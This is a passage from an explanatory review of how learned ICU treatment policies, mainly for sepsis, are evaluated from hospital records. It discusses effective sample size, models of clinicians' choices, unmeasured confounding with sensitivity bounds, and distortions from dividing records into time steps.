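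Only one of these reaches 10%, which *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) describes as a commonly recommended minimum. That study evaluated a policy for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. Its effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, and its largest single weight was 980 trillion. The problem also arises with other intensive care treatments. *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation* (Volkers, Smit and Krijthe) shows how a large gap between a learned ventilation policy and clinical practice makes importance sampling unreliable.

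### A language model kept close to the doctors

The policy with an effective sample size of 1.9 was built to stay near practice. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* describes how it chooses a dose:

1. A language model reads the patient's current measurements as text. Its developers had trained it to predict what doctors would give, and it assigns a probability to each of the 25 treatments.
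2. The system draws eight treatments at random according to those probabilities.
3. A separate network, the critic, which the developers trained on patients' outcomes, scores the treatments drawn. The system sets aside those on which the critic's two internal estimates disagree strongly, unless that would leave none, and recommends the one with the highest score.
4. Another language model writes an explanation. The dose is already fixed, so a persuasive text can't change it.

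This design lets the developers calculate the exact probability of every treatment, which importance sampling requires and free-text advice doesn't provide. It also limits how far the critic can pull the policy away from the imitated doctors, since drawing eight candidates can make a treatment at most eight times as likely as under imitation alone. That limit is fairly tight for one decision, but over ten decisions, about the length of an average stay in the data, it allows a factor of $8^{10}$, or more than a billion.

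On 500 held-out MIMIC-III patients, the doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the policy and 0.667 for the clinicians, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference is 0.214, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. With a rough allowance for discounting, these estimates would mean 3 or 4 deaths per 100 patients under the policy, compared with 15 under the clinicians.

One patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight in that estimate. At 47% of the recorded decisions, the policy's probability of giving the recorded dose differed from the clinicians' by more than a factor of 20, so the estimator capped the ratio of the two. The estimate hardly changed when the developers removed the cap (0.877), but the uncapped estimate also depends on very few patients.

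The interval still excludes zero. A bootstrap draws new samples from the same 500 patients, and this one also kept the fitted models fixed. Each patient is missing from about 37% of the samples. When the patient with the most weight is missing, the weight shifts to a few others whose doctors happened to agree with the policy. The interval measures how much the estimate varies among those few patients, so it can't show how the policy would do for patients whose doctors never tried its advice.

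The developers rely partly on fitted Q-evaluation, which needs no weights and also favoured the new policy, by 0.685 to 0.567. The clinicians' 0.567 can be checked against their doubly robust estimate of 0.667, which gives every patient a weight of 1 and is therefore close to the average outcome the patients actually had. Fitted Q-evaluation was off by 0.10 for the clinicians, nearly as large as the 0.118 gain it estimates for the new policy. If the error is the same for both policies, it cancels out in the comparison, but nobody can check the error for the new one.

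The developers also ran an even simpler check, training a small network only to copy the doctors. Its value should be about 0.667, but the doubly robust estimate was −0.481 (−0.819 to 0.896), which would mean that about three quarters of the patients die. The network differed slightly from the model of the doctors used in the denominators of the importance weights, and these differences multiplied over each stay, reducing the effective sample size to 2.5.

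The researchers then moved to 571 patients at Peking University Third Hospital and enforced overlap. They dropped the fluid dose, leaving five vasopressor levels, and blended every policy with the doctors' estimated habits until no ratio exceeded 20. They also limited how much weight any one patient could carry. The estimated gain was now 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Random dosing, blended in the same way, had the same estimated value as the clinicians, 0.330, presumably because the blending had made it close to ordinary care.

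### The model of the doctors

Errors in the estimate of the clinicians' policy also change the result. In a 2018 study of calibration, Raghu and colleagues found that on a simulated navigation task with 15 steps, an average error of only 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could change the estimated value by more than 50%.

In their sepsis data, the models were worst for the sickest patients, for whom there are few records. The table gives the average distance between each model's probabilities and the reference, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible:

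| SOFA score | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 14–23 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The reference was a count of what doctors did for the most similar held-out patients, which favours the nearest-neighbour method. In a fairer test, Raghu and colleagues divided the patients into two groups, treated one group's care as the "new" policy, and estimated its value from the other group's records. They knew the right answer because doctors had treated the first group that way. With weighted importance sampling, the squared error was 2.48 for nearest neighbours and 4.04 for the neural network when they divided the patients at random. When they divided them partly by vasopressor use, so that the two policies differed more, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65.

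Even the nearest-neighbour method needs arbitrary choices where doctors' decisions are unusual. *POPCORN* (2020) takes the 100 most similar observations and counts how often each treatment was given. If the recorded treatment appears in none of them, it sets that treatment's probability to 3%. One such step can then multiply a weight by at most 33, while a probability of 1%, which would be just as defensible, would allow a factor of 100.

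The eligible-actions study shows how much the choice of model can matter for a claim of superiority. Its researchers used three models of the doctors, and the clinicians' value was 81.1 throughout:

| Model of the doctors | Learned policy's value | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 92.3 | 90.9 |
| Neural network | 86.4 | 79.7 |
| Neural network with memory of earlier steps | 88.8 | 83.4 |

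The advantage falls by half between the first row and the second, and the lower bound drops below the clinicians' value. The learning algorithm also uses the model, so the policy probably changed along with the estimate. An older learning method in the same comparison went from almost six points better than the clinicians to more than one point worse.

The choice of model for the doctors' decisions also changes the effective sample size. Sun and Tang report only the estimates from a nearest-neighbour model, because a neural network gave low effective sample sizes.

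A higher effective sample size is good if it comes from a better model of the doctors' decisions, but a worse model can also raise it. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the classifier that blurred the difference between mild and severe cases made the weights more even, which raised the effective sample size from 32 to 42, but it also made the weighted estimate worse. Researchers therefore need to report the model's calibration, especially for the sickest patients, along with the effective sample size.

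### What more overlap costs

One remedy is to forbid treatments that doctors rarely gave. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulator built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients, allows a treatment in a given patient state only if doctors gave it there some minimum number of times. The minimum has to be fairly high. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician and found 15 states in which doctors had given the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time.

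Ji and colleagues examined one state where patients' measurements were mostly normal. Doctors usually gave 30 millilitres of fluid, barely enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a moderate vasopressor dose. Doctors had chosen this treatment on 6 of 632 occasions. One patient in this state was recovering smoothly from heart bypass surgery, and they judged that the extra fluid would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs.

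Even a minimum of 5% per state would be low for this purpose, because a patient's weight is multiplied by 20 each time doctors take a recommended action that they choose 5% of the time.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* argues that limits based on estimated probabilities aren't enough, because a learning algorithm can exploit gaps in the data by choosing, for patients who did badly, a dose that none of them received. Their deaths then drop out of the estimate, as in the never-treat example. Testing on held-out patients doesn't reliably expose this, because similar patients drop out of that estimate too. The paper proposes allowing a dose only if doctors gave it to a patient with nearly the same measurements.

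The researchers tested the rule on a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, using a scale where random treatment scores 0 and the best known policy scores 100. A method that only required a minimum estimated probability overstated its policy's value by 16 points on average, though the results varied widely between runs. With the new rule, the average estimate was within about a point of the true value.

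Another approach is to use conservative learning algorithms, which make pessimistic estimates for treatments with little data. Two of them did well on that simulator when the state contained everything relevant (true values of 83 and 100), but badly when it left out part of the patient's history (14 and 20). On the MIMIC-III sepsis patients, their estimated values were 26 and 27, compared with 81 for the clinicians.

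Conservative learning methods don't guarantee that a policy overlaps with doctors' recorded decisions either. The stroke policy with an effective sample size of 93.6 patients came from conservative Q-learning. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compares two conservative methods with plain imitation of doctors and reports overlapping confidence intervals.

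Shortening the sequence of decisions increases the share of patients whose treatment matches the policy throughout. With 80% agreement at each step, 11% of patients match fully over 10 steps, compared with 1.8% over 18. Wei and colleagues kept only the first 10 four-hour steps for their test on MIMIC-III and dropped every patient with fewer, which left 13,943. They were testing a method for missing rewards and made no claim about better care. In a comparison with doctors, the same restriction would exclude patients who died or recovered within the first 40 hours, when much of the treatment for shock takes place. Longer steps also reduce the number of decisions. Sun and Tang's effective sample size rose from 48 with one-hour steps to 306 with eight-hour steps, but the longer steps gave a less detailed record of the patient.

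Reducing the number of treatments has a similar effect. The policy with 19 decision regions kept an effective sample size of more than 700 out of 1,000, and the vasopressin rule involves only one decision. But evaluating these simpler policies answers narrower questions. For example, evaluating a policy that only chooses whether to give a vasopressor can't show whether doctors give too much of it.

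Estimators based on how often patients reach each state avoid the long product. With 10,000 patients, 18 steps and 50% agreement, almost no stay matches the policy from start to finish, but about 90,000 of the 180,000 individual steps do, and an estimator that joins steps from different patients can use them. Joining steps is valid only if the state contains everything that matters about the past, so that a patient who reached it after two days of norepinephrine can stand in for one who has just arrived. The estimator also needs some patients in each state to have received the policy's dose.

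*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) supplements each recorded treatment with annotations of how the alternatives would have turned out. In a test on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, ideal annotations raised the effective sample size to 994. In a hospital, the annotations would have to come from something like expert judgment, so the estimate would partly reflect what experts already believe about the policy.

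### Can a policy near practice still be much better?

A policy that agrees with doctors at 80% of steps differs from them at an average of 3.6 steps out of 18. To cut mortality from 20% to 17%, the policy would have to lower the risk of death by an average of about 0.8 percentage points each time it differs. That is possible if doctors' mistakes cluster in a few decisions with large consequences. It is much harder if the mistakes are many small errors in dose, because the policy would have to differ often to correct them.

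Gottesman and colleagues hope for the first kind of gain. They expect an algorithm to identify the best of the doctors' own choices, not a superb treatment that no doctor ever tried, and so help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments".

But a gain of that size would be hard to detect in the records. Even if the fully matched patients were typical of everyone and carried equal weight, detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 17% with the usual error rates would take about 1,350 of them. At 90% agreement per step, that requires a database of about 9,000 patients, and databases that large exist. At 80%, it requires about 75,000, roughly the whole of the AI Clinician's eRI test set, and at 50%, about 350 million. Since real weights are uneven, the true requirements are higher.

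A policy close to current practice can outperform doctors by a useful margin, and a large database might be enough to detect the difference. A policy that differs from doctors at half of all steps might be much better still, but weighting can't show that from any existing records, so the evidence for it comes almost entirely from the outcome model.

In Sun and Tang's results, the estimated advantage shrinks as the effective sample size grows. Policies that depart further from clinicians' decisions may really be better, and those that stay close may have less room to improve. Or the high estimated values of the policies that depart further may come from a few patients who happened to do well. The second explanation seems more likely, since the same pattern appears when the estimator is known to be wrong, as with the chemotherapy simulator. But the first can't be ruled out, because the eligible-actions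 policy had both a reasonable effective sample size and an advantage of 5 to 11 points.

Raghu and colleagues' test with two groups of patients suggests a way to check an estimator. Hospitals treat sepsis differently. In the vasopressin study, for example, doctors in California started the drug at much lower norepinephrine doses than doctors in Pittsburgh. Researchers could treat the Californian pattern as the new policy, estimate its value from the Pittsburgh records, and compare the estimate with what happened in California, after adjusting for differences between the patients. An estimator that predicted the differences in outcomes across many pairs of hospitals would deserve some trust when applied to a learned policy. Researchers would also have to decide how much to soften the policy, where to cap the weights and how to model the doctors' choices before seeing the results, because each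 decision can change the estimate by more than the gain being measured.

Hospitals could also create the missing overlap by randomizing between the usual dose and the policy's dose where doctors consider them equally acceptable. The probability in the denominator would then be known exactly. If a coin flip decided the dose at each of the 3.6 steps where a near-practice policy differs from the doctors, about 8% of patients would receive the policy's treatment throughout. Randomizing once at admission for the whole stay, as in an ordinary randomized trial, would raise that share to half.

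## Treatment decisions made for unrecorded reasons

Even when a database has plenty of overlap, estimates from it can be wrong if doctors chose treatments for unrecorded reasons that also affect the patient's chance of survival. This is called unmeasured confounding. The effective sample size does not detect it, and can even increase because of it.

In the earlier example of 100 patients, the estimated value of treating everyone falls from 0.75 to 0.66 if the hospital never recorded severity, because each patient then appears to have had a 0.5 probability of being treated.

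| Policy | Value with severity recorded | Value with severity missing |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Clinicians | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Treat no one | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The ranking is now reversed. The effective sample size for treating everyone has risen from 32 to 50 because the weights are all equal. Data from a million such patients would give the same wrong ranking with a very narrow confidence interval.

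### Reasons that seldom reach the database

Records often lack a patient's medical history and what doctors see and hear at the bedside. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so their chronic illnesses are missing. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the first antibiotics, and it presumably also makes death more likely. The OVISS researchers named the source of the infection and the time at which doctors controlled it as missing information. Tan and colleagues point out that charted measurements often fail to capture how a patient responded to treatment, yet a doctor who sees no response to a litre of fluid has a good reason not to give another.

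Unrecorded severity makes a treatment look worse than it is, as in the table, but unrecorded decisions to limit care can make it look better. Suppose 100 patients are in a very bad state with high lactate. For 30 of them, the family and doctors agree to move to comfort care, the vasopressor is stopped, and all 30 die. Of the other 70, 50 get a high dose and 20 a low one, and half of each group survive, so the dose makes no difference. In the records, 25 of the 50 patients on a high dose survived, compared with 10 of the 50 on a low dose or none. The estimated survival under a policy of giving everyone the high dose is therefore 50%, although only 35% of the patients survived and no dose would have changed that.

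Unrecorded decisions to limit care matter for the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Its developers tried to exclude patients whose care had been limited, but MIMIC-III has no reliable label for those decisions.

In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, presented at the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium in November 2026, Ren and Liao looked for traces of life support withdrawal in what algorithms learn. They cite studies in which doctors had withdrawn life support from between 0% and 84% of the intensive care patients who died. They trained two systems on MIMIC-III. One, a transformer network, learned to copy the doctors' doses from a patient's measurements and previous doses. The other, designed to resist picking up traces of withdrawal, couldn't use previous doses and learned partly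 from outcomes.

They then replaced every lactate reading in real patients' records with a fixed value, and repeated this for 15 values from low to very high. Doctors should treat more intensively as lactate rises. The second system increased treatment by about 10% over the range, while the copying system's treatment fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate and recovered only partly at the extreme. When blood pressure fell, the copying system also raised the vasopressor dose no faster if heart rate and lactate were worsening too. Yet fitted Q-evaluation gave the copying system the higher value, 65.3 against 63.4.

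Ren and Liao conclude that the system had learned withdrawal as if it were a treatment for high lactate. That is plausible, but they had no labels to confirm it, and no doctor has seen a patient whose lactate changes while every other measurement stays the same. Their own system was also trained with extra emphasis on decisions where doctors gave a drug, which would raise its doses. The audit is still a useful test of a policy because it doesn't depend on the estimated value. The two-point difference in that value is small, but it favours the system with the more worrying behaviour.

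### A small bias at every decision

The error grows when the same hidden reason influences many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a simple model in which half the patients will live and half will die, whether or not they are treated. At every step, doctors are slightly more likely to treat the patients who will live, perhaps because those patients look stronger. $\Gamma$ is the odds of treatment for patients who will live divided by the odds for those who will die. The chance of treatment is $\sqrt{\Gamma}/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma})$ for patients who will live and $1/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma})$ for those who will die.

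Among patients treated at all $T$ steps, survivors then outnumber deaths by $\Gamma^{T/2}$ to 1. An estimator that knows nothing of the hidden reason takes their survival rate as the value of always treating:

| $\Gamma$ | Chance of treatment at each step (will live, will die) | Estimate after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 51%, 49% | 51% | 56% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 55%, 45% | 55% | 73% | 97% |
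| 2 | 59%, 41% | 59% | 85% | 99.8% |

The true value is 50% in every cell. A preference of 51% to 49%, too small for any doctor to notice in their own practice, produces an apparent gain of 20 percentage points over the 18 steps that sepsis studies commonly use.

The model is extreme because its hidden factor never changes and completely determines the outcome. A real hidden factor, such as how ill the patient looks, predicts death imperfectly and changes during a stay. But frailty, undiagnosed heart disease and a family's wishes persist for days and can influence every dose.

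### Bounding the hidden factor

Since nobody can measure an unrecorded factor, researchers can instead ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is sensitivity analysis. For one decision between treating and not treating, a common version assumes that two patients with the same recorded state $s$ can differ in their odds of treatment by at most a factor of $\Gamma$, whatever their unrecorded characteristics $u$ and $u'$:

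$$\frac{\pi_b(1 \mid s,u)\,/\,\pi_b(0 \mid s,u)}{\pi_b(1 \mid s,u')\,/\,\pi_b(0 \mid s,u')} \le \Gamma$$

With $\Gamma = 1$, there is no hidden factor. With $\Gamma = 2$, one patient might have a 50% chance of treatment and another with an identical record a 67% chance.

The researcher then finds the lowest and highest values that the bound allows. In the 100-patient example with severity missing, the 50 treated patients really had a survival of 0.66. The unknown is how the 50 untreated patients would have done with the drug. At worst, they resemble the treated patients who died $\Gamma$ times more than those who survived, and their survival would have been

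$$\frac{0.66}{0.66 + 0.34\,\Gamma}$$

At best the $\Gamma$ multiplies the survivors. Averaging the two halves of the hospital gives these ranges for the value of treating everyone:

| $\Gamma$ | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

The highest value for treating everyone reaches the clinicians' 0.73 when $\Gamma$ is about 2.1, so the claim that treating everyone would be worse than current practice holds only if the hidden factor is weaker than that. Severity in the example is far stronger, raising the odds of treatment from 1:4 to 4:1, which makes $\Gamma$ 16. The range at 16 contains the correct value of 0.75 but is too wide to rank the policies.

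*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a narrow range means the estimate can be trusted despite the confounding, while a wide one means researchers need more data on the hidden factor. Choosing $\Gamma$ is the hard part, and Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking doctors who make the decisions.

### One confounded decision out of many

Bounds for a whole stay quickly become useless if a hidden factor may influence every step. Namkoong and colleagues therefore developed a method for cases in which it influences only one known step, such as the first dose of antibiotics. Doctors decide on that dose with poor information about a newly arrived patient, and the method assumes that they then follow protocols based on recorded measurements.

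They tested it on a simulator of sepsis patients like the one Tang and Wiens used, with stays of at most five steps. They compared policies that differed only in whether antibiotics were given at the first step. The simulated doctors were more likely to give antibiotics to patients who were going to do better anyway. With a true $\Gamma$ of 2, ordinary off-policy evaluation exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics.

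A simple bound, which shrinks every good outcome by a factor of $\Gamma$ and inflates every bad one by the same factor, gave ranges too wide to tell the policies apart. The new method gives narrower ranges by using the recorded outcomes to rule out impossible combinations. When the true $\Gamma$ was 5, it could still show that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, while the simple bound could no longer show this at 1.75. A $\Gamma$ of 5.6 roughly corresponds to one patient having a 70% chance of antibiotics and another, with an identical record, having a 30% chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly reports that conclusions can hold up to a $\Gamma$ above 5 when one decision is confounded, but that the bounds stop being informative near 1.5 when every decision is.

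The result is encouraging for decisions like giving antibiotics on arrival, but much less so for policies like the AI Clinician's, because doctors adjust fluids and vasopressors throughout the stay while continuing to observe the patient. The method also relies on importance weights, and Namkoong and colleagues found that overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps.

### Tighter bounds for every step

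*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) allows hidden factors at all steps but limits them differently. Its parameter $\Lambda$ bounds how far the true chance of moving to a given next state after a given treatment may differ from the estimate from the records. With $\Lambda = 2$, the true chance may be anywhere from half to twice the estimate.

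In one state, the AI Clinician's algorithm valued a low vasopressor dose at 43.6 and a high dose at 51.5. After the high dose, 80% of patients moved to a state worth 60 and 20% to a state worth 20. After the low dose, the shares were 60% and 40%. With $\Lambda = 2$, the high dose's true chance of leading to the worse state could be 40%, which would make it worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20), or 43.6. The low dose's true chance of leading to the better state could be 80%, which would make it worth 51.5. The algorithm's preference for the high dose could therefore be wrong if $\Lambda$ is 2.

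For a whole stay, the calculation works backwards like fitted Q-evaluation, with a pessimistic average at each step:

$$Q^-(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\left[\frac{1}{\Lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^-(s')\big] + \left(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right)\text{CVaR}\big[V^-(s')\big]\right]$$

Here $V^-$ is the worst-case value of the next state, and CVaR is the average of $V^-$ over the worst $1/(\Lambda+1)$ of cases. With $\Lambda = 2$, the recursion weights the ordinary average and the average over the worst third equally. Bennett and colleagues proved that these bounds are sharp, meaning that no tighter bounds are possible without further assumptions or data. Their estimator combines the recursion with ratios of state frequencies, which makes it less sensitive to errors in either.

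They applied it to a sepsis simulator trained on MIMIC-III, with 24 possible treatments. One policy played the part of current practice and produced 20,000 recorded steps. The policy to be evaluated was a deliberately undertrained one. A death scores 0, a recovery 1 and every other step 0.5, so an average of 0.5 means that deaths and recoveries balance. These are the median estimates of the worst-case value over five runs:

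| $\Lambda$ | Backward recursion alone | Weights alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.546 | 0.386 | 0.532 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| 4 | 0.381 | 0.287 | 0.338 |

With no hidden factor, the true value was 0.532, which the combined estimator matched. Its worst-case estimate barely changes at $\Lambda = 2$ but falls sharply at $\Lambda = 4$, where the value would imply a death at about one step in three. Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether deviations that large are realistic. The estimator that uses the weights alone is too noisy to use, because its worst-case estimate rises between $\Lambda = 1$ and $\Lambda = 2$, and a true worst case can't improve when more bad cases are allowed. The table gives no bounds for the policy representing current practice, so readers can't tell from it at what $\Lambda$ a claim of superiority would fail.

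The bounds assume that the hidden factor is drawn anew at every step. A nurse's passing observation fits that assumption fairly well, but heart failure or a decision to limit care does not. Bennett and colleagues cite Namkoong's exponential growth as the consequence of dropping the assumption.

### Replaying a patient's course

Bounds describe averages. A doctor reviewing a death wants to know whether this patient would have lived under the learned policy. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, tried to answer that question. A structural causal model treats each next state as a fixed function of the current state, the treatment and a random term that stands for everything else about the patient. The replay has three stages:

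1. Work out which values of the random terms are compatible with what really happened.
2. Keep those values and replace the doctors' treatments with the policy's.
3. Run the stay again and compare the outcomes.

Even perfect data don't show whether a drug would have saved a patient who died without it. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients survive without the drug and 70 survive with it. The drug may save 10 of the 40 who would have died and harm nobody, or it may save 30 of them and kill 20 of the 60 who would have lived. Both possibilities fit the same survival figures, but a patient who died untreated had a 25% chance of being saved in the first case and a 75% chance in the second.

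Researchers usually assume that a treatment which helps on average harms no one. Oberst and Sontag extended that assumption to states with more than two possible outcomes. In their version, a different treatment could have changed a patient's outcome only to one that it makes more likely relative to the outcome that occurred. They describe such assumptions as untestable.

They propose using the replays to find the patients whose outcomes would have differed most between the policy and the doctors, so that clinicians can read those charts. In their simulated example, this exposed dangerous assumptions in a policy that off-policy evaluation had rated too highly. A chart review can also reveal a reason for treatment that the dataset left out, for instance in a note. But the replays use transition frequencies learned from the records, so hidden confounding biases them too.

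*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) allows for a range of confounding strengths in the replay, using the same simulator with diabetes as the hidden factor. Ignoring diabetes gave inaccurate values, with much larger errors for diabetic patients because the records mostly reflect how patients without diabetes respond to treatment. For patients without diabetes, the correction assumed more confounding than there was and underestimated how much a better policy would help.

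### Instruments, proxies and doses that nobody gave

An instrument is something that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment. Suppose a rota decides which of two doctors sees each patient. One starts vasopressors in 60% of patients and the other in 40%, and their patients' survival rates are 72% and 70%. If the doctors differ in no other way, the 2-point gap comes from treating 20 more patients in every 100, so vasopressors improve survival by 10 points among patients whose treatment depends on who is on duty. That condition is hard to meet, because a doctor who starts vasopressors early may also give antibiotics early. A hospital's habits are an even worse instrument, because hospitals differ in so many other ways.

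Proxy methods use recorded data that carry information about the hidden factor. For example, how often nurses check a patient partly reflects how ill the patient looks. The methods typically need one proxy that has no direct effect on the outcome and another that the treatment doesn't affect, and together the two must capture the hidden factor well. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes work that constructs valid ranges for a policy's value under such conditions.

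*Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) uses a proxy to address a different gap in the records, which may not show the treatment a patient actually received. Nurses may chart a drug late, and an order may differ from what the patient was given. If fluid changes a patient's next measurements, those measurements can serve as a proxy for whether the patient received it. The method starts with a guess at the probability that each patient was treated at each step, fits models of the outcome and the next state, and updates the probabilities. It repeats the fitting and updating until the probabilities settle.

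They compared three simple fluid policies on 500 MIMIC-III stays with complete data for 20 steps. The outcome is the discounted total of SOFA scores, so lower is better:

| Policy | Ordinary doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Allowing for misrecorded fluid (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluid | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) |
| Give fluid if SOFA is 3 or more | 66.9 (64.3 to 69.6) | 65.9 (64.3 to 67.5) |
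| Never give fluid | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |

The ordinary estimates can't distinguish between the policies, while the corrected ones clearly favour always giving fluid. That conflicts with the learned policies that advise less fluid than doctors gave. However, the correction assumes that, once the recorded state and the true treatment are known, a patient's outcome, next measurements and charted treatment are unrelated. Unrecorded severity breaks this assumption because it affects both the outcome and the next measurements. The method could then mistake patients who did well for patients who received unrecorded fluid, and that error alone would make fluid look beneficial. Bian and colleagues say only that hidden treatments may change the conclusions, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

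### A gain that disappeared in stroke patients

Severity can bias an estimate even when the hospital recorded it. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the study of clot-preventing drugs in Korean stroke patients, based its reward mainly on disability three months later, scored from 0 to 6. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated that a learned policy beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048), and by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when the reward also penalized worsening in the first 72 hours.

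The study then trained a model to predict disability from 743 pre-treatment patient characteristics and rewarded policies only for the difference between the actual and predicted results. With the same adjustment to the early penalty, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). With disability after one year as the outcome, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. One point of disability is worth 0.167 on this scale, so even the largest of these gains is less than a tenth of a point.

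Kihun Rhee, who wrote the study, calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding". The prediction depends only on patients' characteristics before treatment, so subtracting it should change the value of every policy by the same amount and leave the gain unchanged. The drop therefore suggests that the regression in fitted Q-evaluation had failed to separate severity from treatment. Part of the drop may have another cause, because Rhee learned a new policy for each reward and estimates that the adjustment could remove up to 27% of a real benefit. Separate analyses of stroke recurrence found no significant difference between treatments. Rhee also tried an instrumental variable and a comparison of trends over time, but the data violated the assumptions of both methods.

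The study also reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101, which would normally mean that only a very strong unmeasured confounder could explain the gain. But the study calculated the E-value from the gain divided by its standard error. That ratio grows with the number of patients even if the gain stays the same, so the E-value measures precision more than resistance to confounding.

### How much would cancel a claimed gain in sepsis

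Few sepsis studies have calculated this. According to Rhee, the AI Clinician paper reports no E-value. The E-value for OVISS is about 1.46. The survey of reinforcement learning for economics describes a MIMIC-III analysis that put plausible confounding between 1.4 and 2.5 on a scale like Bennett's. Planning for the worst case within that range shifted the recommended treatment from fluids towards vasopressors.

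Namkoong's simple model gives a rough estimate of how much confounding could explain the AI Clinician's claimed gain. The policy's estimated value on eRI implies a mortality of about 2% if stays averaged 12 steps, compared with the actual 16.4%, so the odds of survival are nearly 10 times higher. If doctors gave the policy's treatment at every step to 55% of the patients who were going to live and 45% of those who were going to die, this difference alone would multiply the estimated odds by about 11 over 12 steps. It could therefore produce the whole gain even if the policy were no better than the doctors. The model assumes a hidden factor that perfectly predicts death, so a real one would have to influence doctors more strongly. Even so, the ten-point difference is small enough that the size of the claimed gain does not rule out confounding.

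Hospitals could reduce this uncertainty by recording when clinicians decide to limit care, when surgery or antibiotics control the infection, and a short reason for each large change in dose. Doctors' notes already contain some of this information, and Tan and colleagues use them to build a reward. Researchers could add such information to their analyses and check how much the estimated gain changes. A large change would cast doubt on the original estimate, but a small one wouldn't prove that nothing else was missing.

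Randomizing a decision removes the problem for that decision, because a random draw can't depend on how ill the patient looks or what the family wants. If doctors randomized only the first choice between fluid and a vasopressor, researchers could also make an off-policy estimate for that choice from ordinary records and compare it with the randomized result. The difference would include the estimator's other errors as well as confounding, but it would be measured in real sepsis patients, whereas researchers now have to assume a value for $\Gamma$.

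## How turning records into time steps can distort the comparison

A doctor's reason for a dose can be missing from the analysis even when it is in the database. Hospitals record measurements and doses at irregular times, but most learning algorithms need a regular sequence of states and treatments. Researchers therefore divide each stay into equal time steps and summarize each one, which can put events in the wrong order. This is a third reason to doubt the estimates, after poor overlap and unrecorded reasons for treatment.

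*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviews 50 studies of treatment policies learned from health records. In 43 of them, researchers converted the data to regular time steps. In 45, they evaluated the policy only on past records, which is a poor way to detect distortion caused by that conversion.

### Low at 1:00, drug at 2:00, normal at 3:00

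Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 70 at 11 in the evening and drops to 52 at 1:00. At 2:00 the doctors start norepinephrine, and at 3:00 the pressure is 72. It averages 73 between 4:00 and 8:00. A researcher who uses four-hour steps has to fit the events between midnight and 4:00 into one of them, and the result depends on which measurements go with the drug:

| Measurements paired with the drug | Pressure before | Treatment | Pressure after |
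|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading before the drug | 52 | Norepinephrine | 72 |
| Average of the same window (midnight to 4:00) | 62 | Norepinephrine | 73 |
| Average of the preceding window (8:00 to midnight) | 70 | Norepinephrine | 62 |

Only the first row describes what the doctors did. In the second, the state includes the 3:00 reading, which the drug had already raised. A policy learned from data like the second row bases its advice partly on the effects of treatments not yet given. This fault is called temporal misalignment.

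The usual correction is to take the state from one window and the treatment from the next, so that the state contains nothing that happened after the treatment began. Sun and Tang build their data this way, following *Off by a beat*, a 2025 workshop paper on temporal misalignment that Tang wrote with Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo.

In the example, however, the correction produces the third row, which is arguably worse. In that row, the doctors appear to have given norepinephrine to a patient with normal pressure, whose pressure then fell. The reading of 52 that prompted the drug now counts as part of its result, so a recorded reason for treatment has in effect become an unrecorded one.

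### A harmful policy that passes its test

Testing on held-out patients doesn't reveal the same-window error, as an invented example shows. Doctors see 100 patients with low blood pressure and give a vasopressor to 80 of them, chosen without regard to how ill they are. Some patients' pressure recovers within the window, and the researcher records their pressure as normal.

| | Recorded as low | Of whom survived | Recorded as normal | Of whom survived |
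|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got the drug (80) | 20 | 8 (40%) | 60 | 54 (90%) |
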